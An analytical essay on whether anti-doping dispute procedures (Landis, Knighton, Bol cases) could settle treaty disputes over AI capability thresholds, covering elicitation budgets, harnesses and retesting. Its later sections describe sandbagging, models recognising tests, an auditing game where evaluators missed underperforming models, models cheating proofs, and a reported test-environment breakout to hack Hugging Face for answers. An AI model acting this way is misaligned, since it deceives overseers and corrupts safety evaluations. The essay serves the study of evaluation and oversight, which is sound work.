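# Where the anti-doping analogy fails for AI capability disputes

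## How a doping finding is settled and what an AI capability dispute is

The anti-doping analogy is the idea that governments could settle disputes about what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do the way sport settles disputes about drug tests. Sport bans a list of substances, tests athletes' urine and blood in laboratories, and gives an athlete who rejects a result a fixed series of steps for contesting it. An international agreement on AI might likewise impose duties that depend on what a model can do, and its members would need a way to deal with a developer or government that rejects a test result. No such treaty exists, so every treaty example here is hypothetical.

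The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), based in Montreal, writes the common rules against doping, known as the Code. The Code dates from 2003, and its newest edition, the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its signatories are organisations such as international sports federations and national anti-doping agencies, not states. Athletes accept the rules as a condition of taking part in sport. Final appeals go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne.

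### One contested sample

The American cyclist Floyd Landis finished first in the 2006 Tour de France but lost the title over a urine sample. He contested the doping finding in two full hearings, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport's award in *Floyd Landis v. USADA* (2008) gives a dated history of the case.

Cycling officials collected the sample on 20 July 2006, immediately after the race's seventeenth stage. Each sample is divided into two sealed parts, A and B. The laboratory opens A first and keeps B sealed so that it can check a disputed finding on untouched material.

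The French national anti-doping laboratory analysed Landis's A sample in two ways. A gas chromatograph coupled to a mass spectrometer separated and measured the steroids in the urine. A second instrument compared their carbon isotopes, because synthetic testosterone usually has a different isotope ratio from the testosterone the body makes. On 25 July the laboratory sent the International Cycling Union an adverse analytical finding for testosterone from outside the body. An adverse analytical finding is an accredited laboratory's report that a sample contains a prohibited substance or its traces.

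Landis learned of the result on 27 July and asked for the B sample to be analysed. The laboratory did this between 3 and 5 August while his lawyers and his expert, Douwe de Boer, watched. The B sample confirmed the finding.

Before the B sample is analysed under the 2027 Code, the organisation in charge of the case checks whether the athlete holds a medical exemption for the substance and whether the collectors or the laboratory visibly departed from their standards. It then notifies the athlete. For substances such as anabolic steroids, it must also provisionally suspend the athlete on notification. The suspension ends if the B sample does not confirm the A result.

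The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) charged Landis. He asked its review board to dismiss the case, but the board refused on 18 September 2006, and the case went to three arbitrators of the American Arbitration Association. Landis asked them to have the laboratory's raw data processed again, and they appointed a neutral expert, Francesco Botrè, to help with and observe the work. They also let the laboratory run the isotope test on the B samples from his seven other collections during the Tour, over Landis's objection. The A samples from those seven had all tested negative on the first instrument, but the isotope test found testosterone in four of the B samples.

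After a nine-day hearing in May 2007, the arbitrators split two to one against Landis. The majority accepted the isotope result. It rejected a separate charge, based on a high ratio of testosterone to a related compound, because the laboratory had not followed its standard in establishing the ratio. The dissenting arbitrator wrote of a "plethora of laboratory errors" and saw no reliable evidence of doping. The majority disqualified Landis from the Tour and banned him for two years.

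Landis appealed to CAS on 8 October 2007. CAS hears a case afresh, so its three arbitrators had to decide for themselves whether he had doped. They sat for five days in New York in March 2008 and ruled against him on 30 June, a little over 23 months after the seventeenth stage. The Taipei Times (2008) reported their conclusion that the laboratory "did not violate the International Standard for Laboratories". They also ordered him to pay $100,000 towards USADA's legal fees and, according to 6abc's *Cyclist Floyd Landis Loses CAS Appeal* (2008), criticised his expert witnesses for acting as advocates.

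An athlete who loses at CAS can appeal only to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's supreme court, which conducts the limited review that the law on arbitral awards requires. CAS decisions are otherwise final and binding. The American sprinter Erriyon Knighton made such an appeal. He had tested positive in March 2024 for a trace of trenbolone, a steroid (张, 2026, *US sprinter Knighton loses appeal, four-year ban upheld*). A US tribunal accepted that contaminated oxtail was the source and imposed no ban, and USADA chose not to appeal. WADA and World Athletics, the sport's international federation, appealed separately, and CAS imposed a four-year ban in 2025 (Mile A Minute, 2026, *Swiss tribunal rejects Knighton appeal, upholds four-year doping ban*). The Swiss court upheld the ruling in December 2026.

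The outcome of Knighton's case depended on who may appeal. The Code gives this right to the athlete, the other party to the case, the international federation, the national agency of the athlete's country and WADA, and also to the Olympic or Paralympic committee in cases that affect the Games. A case can therefore continue after a national body accepts its own athlete's explanation.

### What the accuser has to prove

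The anti-doping organisation has the burden of proving its case to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel. This standard is higher than a balance of probability, on which a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not, and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, the usual test in criminal trials. Panels must bear in mind how serious the allegation is. The standard is not defined as a percentage. WADA's comment compares it to the standard most countries apply to professional misconduct.

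Under Article 2.1 of the Code, the organisation has to prove only that a prohibited substance was present in the athlete's sample. That presence is itself the violation, so the organisation need not show intent, carelessness or even knowledge. CAS panels call this strict liability. Any reported quantity is enough unless the substance has a decision limit, which is a stated concentration plus a margin for measurement error. The drug need not have improved the athlete's performance. Panels also presume that an accredited laboratory followed its standard until the athlete shows otherwise.

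The practical argument for strict liability is that laboratory tests can detect a substance but not whether the athlete meant to cheat. If organisations had to prove intent, they would usually fail, because the athlete usually holds the evidence. The Code makes athletes personally responsible for whatever enters their bodies.

Fault becomes relevant again when the panel sets the penalty, and the burden of proof moves to the athlete, generally on a balance of probability. The standard ban for a steroid is four years. It falls to two if the athlete shows how the substance entered their body and that the violation was not intentional, and it can fall to nothing if the athlete proves they bore no fault. WADA argued that Knighton had failed to establish the oxtail as the source, and did not need to argue that he had set out to dope.

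An innocent athlete may be unable to meet that burden. Chris Vui, a Samoan rugby international, tested positive for a marker of the steroid nandrolone in August 2023 and suspected a contaminated supplement. According to Briefly News' *Former Bristol Bears Lock Chris Vui Devastated*, he learned of the result 57 days after giving the sample, and by then he could no longer obtain the supplements for testing. His lawyers complained that the doctor representing him at the B-sample analysis had missed parts of it. The CAS panel called this "troubling" but held that it did not invalidate the result, and upheld a four-year ban.

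### Testing what a model can do

A dispute about an AI model would concern a capability, meaning something the model can do under some feasible way of using it, whether or not it usually does. A model that normally declines to write attack software but writes it when someone phrases the request differently has the capability to write attack software.

Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and the developer saves copies of them, called checkpoints, as training goes on. To find out what a checkpoint can do, an evaluator inside or outside the company runs it on a set of tasks and scores the results. The evaluator needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and must choose how many attempts to allow, how much computing to use on each, and whether to train the model further on similar work. This effort to get a model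 to show what it can do is called elicitation. Two competent evaluators who make different choices can get different scores from the same checkpoint.

In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the British government's AI Security Institute says it runs evaluations so that governments, industry and the public understand what the most advanced models can do. It adds that a model that underperforms during testing could lead officials to make wrong decisions.

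A capability threshold is a stated level of capability at which a duty begins, such as adding safeguards or stopping training. AI companies write such thresholds into their own safety policies, on matters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which measures computing rather than capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that developers already use evaluations in "if-then commitments", which are pledges to take a certain step if a model proves able to do a particular thing. The paper prefers evaluations to computing limits for gauging progress between rival countries, because evaluations measure capability more directly. It also says that the other side would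 need to verify that an evaluation was conducted properly.

One capability measure lends itself to a numerical threshold. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, an evaluator gathers tasks of many lengths, times skilled people on them, runs the model on all of them and fits a curve to its successes and failures. A suitable curve is

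p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A horizon of eight hours does not mean that the model runs for eight hours, and it does not mean that the model completes every shorter task. It is a point on a slope.

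### Why sport looks like a useful model

The comparison with anti-doping has no recognised author. Writers on AI treaties have mostly looked to arms control. AMC Insights (2026) cites the American and Soviet inspectors who watched each other's missile plants under a 1987 treaty, and the international agencies for chemical weapons and atomic energy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also draws comparisons with the rules under which banks check their customers. These comparisons mainly concern how to find out what a state or company is doing. Less has been written about what happens when the accused party rejects the inspectors' findings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves open how an international institution should handle violations and keep its responses proportionate. Sport routinely deals with contested findings.

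Anti-doping laboratories are independent of the athletes they test, whereas AI developers carry out many of the evaluations of their own models.

Sport has shared standards too. Signatories to the Code must apply the same list of violations and the same burdens of proof, and a ban that one of them imposes binds the others in every sport. New Zealand's rules on proving doping, in the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3*, reproduce the Code's text almost word for word, including the explanatory comments. An AI developer facing several national regulators has no comparable shared standards.

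The third attraction is a quick and final appeal, but the record is mixed. Most parties have only 21 days to appeal, WADA has a further 21, and the parties can agree to skip the first hearing and go straight to CAS. Yet Landis waited 23 months for his final answer, Vui about three years, and Knighton more than two and a half. Sport can tolerate such delays partly because it can provisionally suspend athletes. Americas Rugby News reports that World Rugby suspended Vui on 27 September 2023, in the middle of the World Cup, and he did not play professionally while his case went on. An equally long dispute over an AI model could easily outlast the model's commercial life, so a treaty body that copied the appeal without the suspension would often rule too late to matter.

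The anti-doping model also has critics. In a United Nations lecture on international anti-doping law, Pavot described it as both "a model of universal cooperation" and a field of political and legal tension.

### An invented dispute

Suppose a treaty requires special safeguards for any model with a time horizon above eight hours. An evaluator from the expert body set up by the member states tests a newly trained model and reports a horizon of nine hours. The developer replies that its own tests give seven, and its government agrees and denies that the safeguards are required.

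The two figures imply similar success rates. If b in the formula above is 0.8, a model with a nine-hour horizon completes about 52% of eight-hour tasks and a model with a seven-hour horizon completes about 47%. The parties could run the same tasks, agree on the result of nearly every task and still get estimates on opposite sides of the line.

The developer also objects that the evaluator used a harness and a computing budget that no customer would pay for, and the evaluator answers that the treaty concerns what the model can do. The evaluator wants the exact checkpoint and the test logs, but both are on the developer's machines, and the developer has since updated the model. The two sides also disagree about whether the evaluator's tasks measure the ability that worried the treaty's drafters. The treaty binds the developer's government rather than the company that built the model.

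Four differences from the Landis case lie behind this dispute, and each needs testing against hard cases from sport. First, the contents of Landis's urine samples were fixed, while a model's measured ability depends on the effort that goes into eliciting it, although the isotope test did find testosterone in samples that had passed the first test. Second, an accredited laboratory kept Landis's samples, whereas a developer normally keeps its own checkpoints. Third, the Prohibited List covers substances, while a capability threshold refers to an ability, but anti-doping organisations can also infer doping from an athlete's blood values over time without finding any substance. Fourth, the accused in Landis's case was an individual athlete, while under a treaty it would be a state acting for a company.

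## A stored urine sample and a stored model

The laboratory that tested Landis could go back to his urine and analyse it again. One argument against using sport's procedures for AI starts from this fact and runs in four steps:

1. A urine sample does not change after the collector seals it.
2. The amount of a drug in the sample does not depend on who analyses it or how hard they try.
3. A model's measured ability does depend on how hard the evaluator tries.
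4. Sport checks a finding by testing the same material again and expecting the same answer, so its checks do not carry over to models.

There is strong evidence that a model's measured ability depends on effort. The claims about urine samples need more qualification, and the conclusion holds for only some anti-doping procedures.

### Capability at a given budget

Take one checkpoint and one set of tasks. An elicitation method m is one complete set of the evaluator's choices, from the harness and prompts to any further training. Let S(m) be the average score that the method would give over many repetitions, and let c(m) be its cost. The model's capability at budget B is the best score over all methods that cost no more than B:

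C(B) = max S(m), over all m with c(m) ≤ B

An evaluator can try only a few methods. If one of them costs less than B and scores 60%, then C(B) is at least 60%, because C(B) is a maximum over methods. An untried method might score 80%, so a test gives only a lower bound on capability. Claiming an upper bound requires a further argument, for instance that the score stopped rising as spending increased.

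C(B), the capability that can be elicited with budget B, cannot fall as B grows, because a larger budget still covers every method that a smaller one did. It also has no natural ceiling, because further training counts as elicitation and a developer with enough money could train a weak model into a strong one. A treaty that referred to "what the model can do" without naming a budget would therefore not define a quantity.

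### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and the score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people need. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

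With the foundation's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The Provider Adapter run scored higher and cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098. An evaluator who had used only the Standard harness would have correctly measured performance with that harness but underestimated C($26,098) by at least 37 percentage points.

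Raising the reasoning setting within one harness did not reliably raise the score. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% at "none" and 17.5% at "low". With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even at "none".

ARC Prize treats both harnesses as valid. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. The second measurement matters more for a treaty concerned with danger, since people who want to misuse a model will choose the harness that works best.

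OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once staff turned on retained reasoning and the condensing of long conversations. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the higher figure, but a developer close to a treaty threshold would have an interest in the lower one and could defend it by arguing that the standard harness is neutral.

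The result of retesting a stored model depends on money as well as software. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test of 68 of the harder problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, and the four other models solved none.

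Even this count depended on a $300 spending limit for each attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when they ran the test, so they metered its spending at an older model's prices. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and its failed attempts had used $545 to $572 each. One attempt solved a third problem for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it exceeded the limit.

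Further attempts used larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems. It solved two of the five in only one attempt out of three, so an evaluator who tried either problem once would probably have recorded a failure. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but the whole effort cost over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the official run. Negotiators would have to decide whether a treaty's budget covers only the successful run or also the search that led to it.

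The AI Security Institute (AISI) has directly measured how a model's time horizon changes with its budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes. AISI uses a stricter time horizon, which requires success 80% of the time. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that the most advanced models had a horizon of roughly two hours on its cyberattack tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. An eight-hour treaty threshold on this measure would fall between the two.

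Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a long horizon. No model completed one simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

This sensitivity is fairly new. AISI found that until late 2025, many models stopped improving early, so a bigger budget mostly added cost without improving results. The sensitivity also varies by task. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Where scores have levelled off, two evaluators with different budgets should get similar results, and a second test can work much as it does in sport.

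### A checkpoint is more fixed than urine

The amount of urine in a stored sample is limited, and each analysis uses some of it up. For this reason, the International Olympic Committee preferred to hold samples back for its reanalysis programme until better tests existed (IOC, 2017). According to The Conversation, an athlete cannot have the leftover urine tested at another laboratory and can only ask experts to review the first laboratory's data.

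Unlike a urine sample, a model checkpoint can be copied exactly and run any number of times, so ten evaluators could test identical copies at once. Answers may differ between runs, because a model's output is usually partly random, but the weights stay the same. A separate question, about custody, is whether the evaluators received the model the developer actually uses.

A urine result depends partly on the analyst. The drug is either in the sample or not, but laboratories differ in their ability to find it, and their methods improve. The IOC's stored samples show how much the methods have improved.

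Laboratories carried out about 4,800 tests at the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The IOC later selected 1,053 of the stored samples for reanalysis, which led to 65 doping cases. Five came from a first round in 2009 and the other 60 from reanalysis in 2016, when laboratories had better methods and the IOC had more intelligence about whom to test.

The programme for London 2012 was larger. The International Testing Agency (2022), which runs anti-doping work for the IOC and many sports federations, reported that 2,727 samples from those Games had been reanalysed. This led to 73 violations, and the IOC withdrew 31 medals. Most of the cases came from a test that did not exist in 2012, which detects long-lasting traces of steroids. The programme chose samples by risk, so these figures do not give a rate for all athletes, but they show that many of the original negative results reflected the limits of the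 method.

In this respect the laboratory in 2012 was like an evaluator with a weak harness. It tested the sample with the tools it had, and its result set a minimum on what the sample might contain.

### What a negative result is worth

Surveys of athletes suggest that negative drug tests are generally weak evidence that an athlete is clean. At the 2011 athletics world championships in Daegu, South Korea, researchers asked competitors whether they had doped in the past year. A private random choice decided whether each athlete answered that question or a harmless one, so no single answer incriminated anyone. Because the researchers knew the odds, they could still estimate the share of all competitors who had doped. According to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, the estimate was 43.6%, while 0.5% of the biological tests at the event were positive. At the Pan-Arab Games in the same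 year, the figures were 57.1% and 3.6%.

The survey figures are disputed. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports another survey conducted at the same events. It placed the doping question among four harmless statements about birthdays, so that no answer revealed whether a particular athlete had doped. The resulting estimates of doping were 21.2% for Daegu (95% confidence interval 9.7% to 32.7%) and 10.6% for the Pan-Arab Games. The analysis also suggested that about 32% of respondents in Daegu had not followed the instructions. Petróczi and colleagues, who belong to a WADA working group on the subject, warn against assuming that the higher estimate is closer to the truth. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled many such studies and put past-year doping among competitive athletes at 14.3%, according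 to *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research*.

Even the bottom of the lower estimate's range, 9.7%, is almost twenty times the rate of positive tests in Daegu. Part of the gap arises because the surveys cover a whole year, while a urine test detects only what is still in the body. An athlete who doped earlier in the year but stopped in time would correctly test negative.

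Failed AI tests are also a poor guide to a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did not complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment when AISI tested it. AISI cautioned that this "does not necessarily show" that the model is weak at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network. A model may also fail deliberately, which is called sandbagging.

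Published failures often lack the details a reader needs to interpret them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined academic papers that tested language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. They argue that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about a test configuration.

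### The difference that remains

So in both fields, a negative result is weak evidence and a sound positive is strong evidence. The fields differ in what happens when two results disagree.

The A and B samples come from the same collection, so either both should contain a banned steroid or neither should. If one laboratory finds the steroid and the other correctly reports none, something has gone wrong with a test or a bottle. Sports authorities are therefore justified in treating disagreement as a reason for doubt.

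Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% differ, but neither is a mistake. A verified success proves that the model can do the task under some method, however often it later fails. Astra proved Erdős problem 548 in one of three attempts. The two failures are evidence about its reliability and cost, but they do not invalidate the proof.

This reasoning is simplest when the threshold is whether a model can do something at all. A time horizon, by contrast, depends on a success rate, so a single success on an eight-hour task does not establish a horizon of eight hours. To establish one, the evaluator needs many tasks, and the evidence is statistical.

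### When a success misleads

A success proves capability only if it is genuine, and there are three common ways in which it may not be.

If the solution to a test problem was in a model's training data, the model may be repeating it. Adamczewski and Bloom chose unsolved problems partly because there was no solution to memorise, but that protection lasts only until a problem is solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI's remedy is to leave out any problem that someone solved before a model's training data ends, and to compare models on the rest.

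The model may have cheated, for example by redefining a term in Lean so that a hard conjecture becomes trivially true, or by adding the conclusion as an assumption. Adamczewski and Bloom used a checker that accepts a proof only if it proves the original statement, unchanged, from a short list of permitted assumptions, and that repeats the whole verification in a separate environment. Few tests have such strict checks, so for most of them the evaluator has to read the logs and decide how to count a run in which the model cheated.

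The evaluator may have been lucky. C(B) is defined as a maximum over the methods' true average scores, but an evaluator sees only noisy results. Suppose a model's true horizon is seven hours, so by the earlier formula it completes 47% of eight-hour tasks. An evaluator tries ten slightly different prompts that don't change the model's true success rate, and runs each on 100 new eight-hour tasks. The standard error of each result is about five percentage points. The best of the ten results will average about 55%. In more than nine cases out of ten, at least one result will be above 50%, and an evaluator who reported the best one would wrongly place the model above an eight-hour threshold.

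The standard remedy is to choose the method on one set of tasks and then score it once on a new set. This still allows a legitimate search for a good method but removes the gain from luck.

### Peter Bol's two samples

Sport needs its second test because laboratories sometimes produce doubtful positives. The Australian 800-metre runner Peter Bol gave a urine sample in October 2022, and the laboratory reported synthetic erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. The body makes its own EPO, so the analyst has to tell the synthetic form from the natural one.

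According to Sport Integrity Australia's *Statement on the Peter Bol matter*, the rules already required a second opinion from a specialist in WADA's EPO working group before a laboratory could report an EPO finding. Bol was provisionally suspended on 10 January 2023. In February his B sample came back as "atypical", meaning it needed further investigation. Because this did not confirm the A sample, his suspension ended, but the case stayed open. Sport Integrity Australia stressed that an atypical result was not negative.

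Sport Integrity Australia then had the samples reanalysed by another accredited laboratory and another EPO specialist. It said this produced "varying expert opinions" and that the A sample was now reported as negative. It dropped the case on 1 August 2023, ten months after the test, and WADA agreed to review the EPO process.

Bol's result went from positive to negative because the expert reading of his urine changed, without any change needed in the urine itself. This counts against the claim that urine findings do not depend on the analyst. The B-sample rule still worked. The experts disagreed about a question with one right answer, whether this urine contained synthetic EPO, and their disagreement was a good reason not to punish Bol.

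### Two evaluators with different budgets

Suppose a treaty applies the same rule to a model and sets its threshold at eight hours on AISI's 80% time horizon. One evaluator allows 50 million tokens per task and reports 14 hours. The developer asks for a second test, and another evaluator allows only five million tokens per task.

AISI's figures imply that a twentyfold increase in tokens multiplied the horizon by seven. If the horizon grew steadily in between, a tenfold increase would multiply it by about 4.5, and the second evaluator would report about three hours. Under the B-sample rule, the second test would fail to confirm the first and the finding would lapse.

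Yet both evaluators may have done their work correctly. The first showed that C(50 million) is at least 14 hours, and the second showed that C(5 million) is at least three hours. Both results can be true, and together they place the model above the threshold at the larger budget. A developer who could choose the second evaluator would choose the one with the smallest budget.

The order of the tests is also a problem. In sport, the laboratory does not open the B sample if the A sample is negative. Under the same rule, if the evaluator with five million tokens had gone first, the model would have passed and nobody would have run the larger test.

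**B-sample confirmation can work for AI if the second test uses the same conditions as the first.** The second evaluator should use an identical copy of the checkpoint, the same harness and the same budget, with new tasks drawn from the same pool. This can expose a software error, a leaked answer or a lucky run. It cannot show whether the budget was reasonable, so the treaty has to set the budget beforehand.

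The repeat test should also not work as a veto, because honest repeats differ by chance. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a model completes 58 of 100 tasks in the first test and 49 of 100 in the second. A veto would cancel the finding because the second score is below the threshold. Combining the results is better, and gives 53.5% with a standard error of about 3.5 points. That is still too close to 50% to support a finding, but the problem is too little evidence, and another hundred tasks could settle the question either way.

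Low results need a different rule from the one in sport. Any party should be able to challenge one by producing a higher score within the treaty's budget, and the evaluators would then repeat that test in the same way. A higher score confirmed by the repeat should replace the low scores, however many there are.

### Testing a stored model again later

**Storage with later reanalysis suits AI better than sport.** Evaluators can retest a stored model whenever someone finds a better method, whereas each test uses up some of a urine sample. The IOC therefore had reason to wait until close to its deadline, which was eight years for the London samples and is now ten. A treaty body could retest a model every year.

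Testers may also find more abilities in a stored model over time, because harnesses improve and, as AISI points out, falling token prices make affordable some abilities that were once too expensive to use. A checkpoint that was below the threshold one year could be above it two years later on the same dollar budget, with the same weights.

Another advantage of an old checkpoint is that its training data ends at a known date, so evaluators can test it on problems that people solved later and be sure it was never trained on the answers. This holds only if they keep the checkpoint off the internet and do not train it on newer material. They also have to keep the software that runs it, which may be harder to preserve than the file itself.

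A late finding would have to carry different consequences for a developer than for an athlete. The London programme looked for substances that were already prohibited in 2012, so the athletes it caught had broken a rule they knew at the time. A developer whose model crosses the threshold only because someone has since invented a better harness may have done nothing wrong. The developer should have to add safeguards from the day of the finding, and punishment should depend on whether it knew of the higher score or avoided looking for it.

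A late finding can also fix less in an AI dispute than in a doping case. The IOC can take back a medal ten years later and give it to the next athlete. If a developer has published a model's weights before the finding, other people may already have copies, and the developer cannot add safeguards to those.

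## Models that underperform and evaluators that miss it

Unlike a urine sample, which cannot respond to being tested, a model produces its answers during the test, so the test conditions can affect how well it does.

Apart from real weakness, a low score has three possible explanations. The evaluator may have used a poor harness or too small a budget. The developer may have trained the model to score low. Or the model may recognise the test and score low without anyone having trained it to.

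Developers can also cause hidden underperformance by accident. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) give the example of a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability with a shallow method that only suppresses it. The developer would then sincerely report that the ability was gone.

If a treaty requires safeguards for models with a dangerous capability, a model that has the capability needs them, no matter who or what lowered its score. The reason for the low score matters only for assigning blame. An evaluator could therefore settle the capability question by getting the model to score as high as it can, without learning why it first scored low.

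### Evidence that models recognise tests

Taylor and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which leading models showed awareness of being evaluated, behaved differently during evaluations, or adjusted their scores to resemble those of weaker models.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. According to Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, the models were after the answers to the test they were taking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. On either account, the models were acting on the fact that they were in a test, but they were trying to score higher, whereas a sandbagging model tries to score lower.

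Neither the experiments nor the incident shows a commercial model hiding a dangerous ability of its own accord. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not do this undetected without special training, but say they cannot give strong assurances.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, at AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested whether evaluators would notice a model that underperformed. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two scored below their ability on some tests, and the other three were honest. A blue team of the same size received all five models, along with their scores on tests of reasoning, coding, science, hacking and tic-tac-toe. It had to say which models were underperforming and on which tests.

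To count as underperforming, a model had to score at least ten percentage points below its real ability on at least one test, and the red team had to be able to prove it. An honest model could score at most five points below the model it was made from. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-argument, to attract false suspicion.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity, but it could not train the models. It classified one model out of five correctly. It flagged all three honest models and missed Cedar, one of the two underperformers. Its report recommended deploying only Cedar.

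In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on correct answers. It had not yet learned its first-phase results. It classified two of the five models correctly.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking only | Caught | Missed |
| Maple | Honest | False alarm | Cleared |
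| Baobab | Honest | False alarm | False alarm |
| Yew | Honest | False alarm | False alarm |

Yew was a small, weak model that the red team had padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger. The blue team had an unpadded copy of the same model as a trusted reference, but still put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95% because it expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better. Treaty inspectors who expect a rival state's new model to be strong could easily make the same mistake.

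The blue team did better in a trial round, catching one of two underperformers and raising no false alarms. The red team had made only a token effort at disguise for that round.

### What one correct demonstration can do

Training on a single correct solution to a test question brought out the full ability of both underperforming models on that kind of test. Changing the prompts worked far less well and sometimes improved honest models more than dishonest ones.

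The blue team missed Oak in the second phase partly because it ran out of time to train any model on the hacking tasks. When the researchers trained Oak on those tasks after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. They warn that success by people who already know the answers is weak evidence of what a blind team would have achieved.

The size of the rise does not measure how much a model was hiding. Oak's real shortfall on the hacking tasks was only 13 points, so the training did more than undo the underperformance. Honest models improved too, with Baobab gaining ten points on the science questions. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so copying one winning game was enough.

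Training is therefore better at removing underperformance than at identifying it. A treaty body that only needs to know what the model can do within the budget can accept this, but it would still have to score the trained model on new questions to avoid repeating the tic-tac-toe mistake. A body that wants to accuse a developer of concealment has a harder task, because an honest model's score can rise in the same way.

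Taylor and colleagues caution that it may be easier to elicit full performance from their planted models than from a model that underperforms because of its own goals. Such a model might do well on the tasks used in training and continue to underperform elsewhere. Even Oak, which had no such goals, did not improve at hacking after training on other kinds of tests.

The method also needs a correct solution for the model to learn from, and open-ended research may not have one. This seriously limits its use for a treaty threshold based on time horizons, where the longest tasks matter most.

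### How sport tests its laboratories

Sport has a version of the test-recognition problem, but it arises in the laboratory, where analysts may take more care with a sample if they know it is a check on their work.

The 2027 version of WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* uses two kinds of test sample. With a blind sample, the laboratory knows that WADA is checking it but not what the sample contains. A double-blind sample looks like any athlete's, so the laboratory doesn't know that WADA is checking it.

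A laboratory has to analyse at least 40 blind samples before WADA accredits it. It analyses 10 as a candidate, 15 over about a year on probation, and 15 in a final test, whose results it must normally report within seven days of opening the samples. In its first year after accreditation, it must get a second opinion from another laboratory before reporting any adverse finding. It must analyse at least 3,000 samples a year to stay in practice.

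According to *New statistical framework for interlaboratory evaluation of anti-doping testing results by WADA* (Meija, Possolo and colleagues, 2024), WADA regularly sends urine and blood samples to accredited laboratories, which need satisfactory results to keep that status. At a major event such as the Olympics, WADA may add double-blind samples.

A laboratory could avoid false positives by using an insensitive method that rarely finds anything. For substances that have no threshold, WADA prevents this by setting minimum required performance levels, which are concentrations that every laboratory must be able to detect.

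WADA's expert group must recommend restricting or suspending a laboratory that reports two false positives or three false negatives in blind tests within 12 months. If errors in routine work are included, the limits are three false positives, four false negatives or any combination of four errors. Errors count separately only if their causes are unrelated.

A false positive that has consequences for an athlete is treated more severely. The laboratory must immediately stop the affected analyses, and it loses its accreditation for repeated false positives of this kind. Laboratories can appeal to CAS.

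Accreditation also shortens disputes over findings. WADA treats a method within a laboratory's accredited scope as fit for purpose, so the laboratory does not have to produce its validation data to defend a result. An athlete can still argue, as Landis did, that the laboratory did not follow its standard. If an AI evaluator is not accredited, the developer could begin by questioning whether the evaluator's method works.

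### Two out of five under laboratory rules

The blue team made three false positives and one false negative in the first phase, and two false positives and one false negative in the second. An anti-doping laboratory with the same record would reach the limit of two false positives in blind tests in either phase, and the limit of four errors of any kind in the first.

The rule about unrelated causes might spare the blue team. Taylor and colleagues attribute the failure in the first phase largely to the team's reliance on transcripts and prompts, so WADA's experts might treat the three false alarms as one error. If a laboratory were still seeking accreditation, WADA would require it to correct the cause before accrediting it.

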